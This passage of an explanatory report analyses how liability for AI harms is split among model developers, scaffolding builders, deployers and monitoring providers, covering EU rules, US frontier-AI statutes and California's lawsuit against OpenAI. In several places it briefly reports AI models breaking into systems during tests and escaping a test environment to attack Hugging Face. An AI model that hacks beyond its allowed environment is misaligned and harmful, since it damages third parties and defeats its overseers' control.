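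Another rule would make the developer liable only if the doctor checked. This gives the doctor a strong reason to check, and De Chiara and colleagues find that it removes much of the case for making the doctor liable outright. But it can also lead doctors to check solely to shift liability to the developer. For low-risk activities, this wasteful checking appeals more to doctors when checks are worse at finding hallucinations, because a check that finds a problem leaves the doctor liable.

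The model has no software company between the developer and the doctor, and nobody else who could check the advice. It also assumes that the doctor judges the AI's average accuracy correctly, but a clinic may not be able to tell how often its assistant is wrong.

### European rules on developers, sellers and users

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties that apply before anyone is harmed. As Reed and colleagues explain, a company that trains a general-purpose model must document its training and testing and inform the companies that adapt it. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer must also evaluate it, guard against misuse and report serious incidents. The information developers pass on can be generic. For example, a developer must document known biases in its training data but doesn't have to predict how they would affect a particular bank.

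A company that sells a *high-risk* system, such as one for screening job applicants, must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, even if it rents the underlying model. The software company would have this duty if its assistant counted as high-risk, which is more likely if the assistant recommends treatment than if it only drafts notes.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the instructions, arrange competent human oversight, make sure the input data is good enough, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend the system if risks emerge. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties to take care, not guarantees that nobody will be hurt. The duty to suspend the system, however, is absolute.

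Under the Act, anyone who substantially changes a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of its original supplier. For general-purpose models, guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand medical notes would use a tiny fraction of that. Because the threshold is based on computing power rather than damage, it can miss small amounts of fine-tuning that weaken a model's safety training.

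An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so for now the Act mainly binds developers.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs liability after an injury and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. De Chiara and colleagues explain that it treats software and AI systems as products and imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the producer was at fault. Blycha and colleagues note that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people can be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after its sale.

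Under the Directive, the maker of a finished product and the maker of a defective component can each be liable for the whole loss. An injured patient could therefore claim from the software company or, if the model was defective, from the developer. The clinic would normally fall outside the Directive because it only uses the product. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have presumed users to be at fault for many kinds of damage, but the EU withdrew it. A patient's claim against the clinic therefore depends mostly on national law.

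Older European rules often put the duty on the user. Under data protection law, a company that decides to process personal data is responsible for what its AI does with that data. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because choosing to use the system made the authority responsible for its output.

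In practice, such duties are less strict than they look. Regulators issue guidance on how to comply and are often lenient with a company that followed it, even if the result was bad. Reed and colleagues estimate that the standard falls between reasonable care and an absolute obligation.

### American statutes for the largest developers

Illinois, New York and California have passed similar laws for developers of the most powerful models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three are consistent enough to work as a national standard. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect in January 2027. Amendments in 2026 limited the RAISE Act's definition of a large developer to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as AI Law Wiki's *New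 York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports.

The Illinois law also takes effect in January 2027, but its most demanding duties begin a year later. The engrossed bill, a late version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also have revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that the California and New York laws lack, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings.

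The law covers only very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An invented blood test falls far below that threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably not have qualified, since they injured nobody and seem to have caused limited damage.

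The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million every 16 minutes. A fine this small is unlikely to change a developer's plans, though an embarrassing audit report might. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The state's emergency management agency can separately charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a required statement about its ownership and contacts. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

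Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both would therefore pay nothing for critical harms caused by mere carelessness. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, this would remove the developer's reason to invest in safety unless customers could judge from the reports how safe the model was.

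Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 also differ on which layer would be liable. The RISE Act would shield developers from many claims over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work, provided the developers disclosed how the AI worked and where it failed. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective AI systems, and could treat a deployer that substantially modified a system as a developer.

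California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, applies to several layers. It prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that another company was more to blame.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, is a test of whether general law can make a developer pay for risks to people who aren't its customers.

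One of California's claims against OpenAI concerns unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning that it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. An economist would make a similar comparison to decide whether OpenAI had taken enough care. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on either claim.

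The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents OpenAI reported to the attorney general as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court might instead count violations by, say, how many people read a misleading statement. But the state's other demands probably matter more. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to monitor its models and secure its test environments.

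OpenAI replies that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The last point doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI was careless, but it shows a limit of lawsuits. Unlike a statute, which binds all developers, a court order would bind only one and leave its rivals free to carry on as before.

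Most other cases against OpenAI concern ChatGPT and its users. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, count seven product liability suits that month, all over alleged psychological harm. Florida then filed the first such suit by a state, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were suing the company by November 2026. British Columbia is suing over monitoring, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

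None of these cases is likely to settle how separate companies should divide responsibility, because OpenAI both trains the model and sells the finished product. *Mobley v. Workday* comes closer, because Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a US court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The seller of a finished product may therefore share responsibility for a decision that its customer seems to have made.

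### Which layers the laws reach

| Law | Model developer | Scaffolding builder | Deployer | Monitoring provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and informs; tests the riskiest models | Full duties if it sells a high-risk system | Oversight and logs for high-risk systems | Mostly indirect, through its customers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable if its model is a defective component | Liable for defective products | Usually outside | Liable if its product is a defective component |
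| Illinois, New York and California frontier laws | Largest developers only | Usually outside | Outside | Illinois requires auditors to be independent |
| California AB 316 | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Same | Same | Same if it develops, modifies or uses AI |

In the shared-revenue game, the dangerous kind of regulation is a weak standard that applies only to the downstream company. None of the new laws in the table sets one. The closest match is the older European approach, in which a bank or hospital is responsible for an outcome but the regulator accepts reasonable diligence. The RISE Act would also come close, since doctors would keep their duty of care while developers would be shielded from liability. Either could let a developer cut back on safety, but only if it had been investing voluntarily and its income didn't fall much when it stopped.

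Even then, the effect of a duty depends largely on how the parties' efforts combine. In the weakest-link example with stakes of 10 and 5, suppose only the deployer has a legal duty to supply 2.01 units. The developer is willing to match anything up to 2.30, so it also supplies 2.01 and the parties reach the joint optimum. A duty on the deployer can make a developer do more if their efforts are complements, and may lead it to do less if they are substitutes.

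The American frontier laws set standards only for upstream developers, an approach that never backfires in the shared-revenue game. Their weakness is that they cover only catastrophic risk and the largest developers. Once its high-risk duties begin, the AI Act will bind both developers and deployers, as in the game's best outcome. But the two duties may not fit together well, because developers provide generic information and deployers need to know about one particular use. Britain plans something similar in finance. Reed and colleagues expect it to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would give them some of the same governance duties as the banks they supply.

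Scaffolding builders can avoid safety duties most easily. In Europe, a builder whose product isn't high-risk has few duties under the AI Act, whatever tools and permissions it gives an agent. In Illinois, the law doesn't treat a builder that rents a model as the model's developer, and it doesn't count harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. If a builder adds a dangerous permission, the result could therefore be harm for which neither the builder nor the model's developer has a duty under that law. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive applies to such a builder, but only after someone has been injured.

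Monitoring providers have few direct duties under any of these laws. Illinois requires auditors to be independent and competent, but it regulates the developer that hires them. Its law does not cover a company that sells a poor filter or, like Irregular, runs a test that reaches the real internet. Such a company could still face an ordinary negligence claim, but only if the organisations it harmed noticed the harm.

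### Where the duty should fall

Putting the duty on developers has practical advantages. There are few of them to supervise, they can usually pay, and one repair reaches thousands of products. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, developer liability is also better once an AI is so reliable that nobody would check it anyway. But the developer doesn't know that a particular clinic lets the assistant order blood tests. A clinic that could pass every loss upstream would have less reason to read the assistant's drafts, and in the model, this lack of checking does the most harm when the AI is good but not excellent.

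The clinic knows how it uses the assistant and can switch it off, so a liability rule could hold it responsible for the results. Most clinics can't tell which models are safe. If they could, they would pay more for safe ones, and developers would have a reason to improve. Reed and colleagues add that liability can make a company prefer ignorance. Careful monitoring produces evidence that the company knew about a problem, while a company that hardly monitors can say it didn't know. A rule that penalizes the clinic for problems it knew about, but not for those it should have found, could therefore lead it to keep fewer logs.

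Blycha and colleagues leave open whether an agent's deployer should be strictly liable. They warn that companies may stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Stopping would be a good result for an agent whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, but a loss if the only problem was that insurers lacked the records to price the risk.

Reed and colleagues prefer to divide the duty according to what each company contributes, knows, controls and can prevent, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft funded their research, but that is no obvious reason to distrust the proposal, which would add duties for companies like Microsoft. A more serious objection is that each company may do less to prevent harm when it bears only part of the loss.

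The effect of shared liability depends on what the companies share. In the earlier contract example, an accident costs $1,000,000 and has a 30 percent chance of happening if neither company acts. The developer's $80,000 measure and the software company's $30,000 of reviews each lower that chance by ten percentage points. Suppose the whole loss falls on a patient. If the law divides liability equally between the companies, the measure reduces the developer's expected liability by only $50,000, which is less than the measure costs, so the developer leaves it out.

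If each company instead has its own duty and owes the whole loss when it alone neglects that duty, a developer that skips the measure faces a 20 percent chance of paying $1,000,000. It will spend the $80,000. Even a software company with only $200,000 in assets would do its reviews, because skipping them would cost it $40,000 on average. The patient is worse off in one respect, because if both companies do their duty, the patient bears the loss from the remaining 10 percent chance of an accident.

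The law could avoid this by making the developer pay compensation whenever the software company has done its reviews. Taking the measure would then cost the developer $180,000, including expected compensation, and skipping it would cost $200,000, so the developer would still take it. The software company would still do its reviews to avoid being liable itself. De Chiara and colleagues analyse this kind of conditional liability and warn that the evidence it requires may be unavailable or too expensive to bring to court. The court would have to know whether someone read the drafts or only clicked to approve them.
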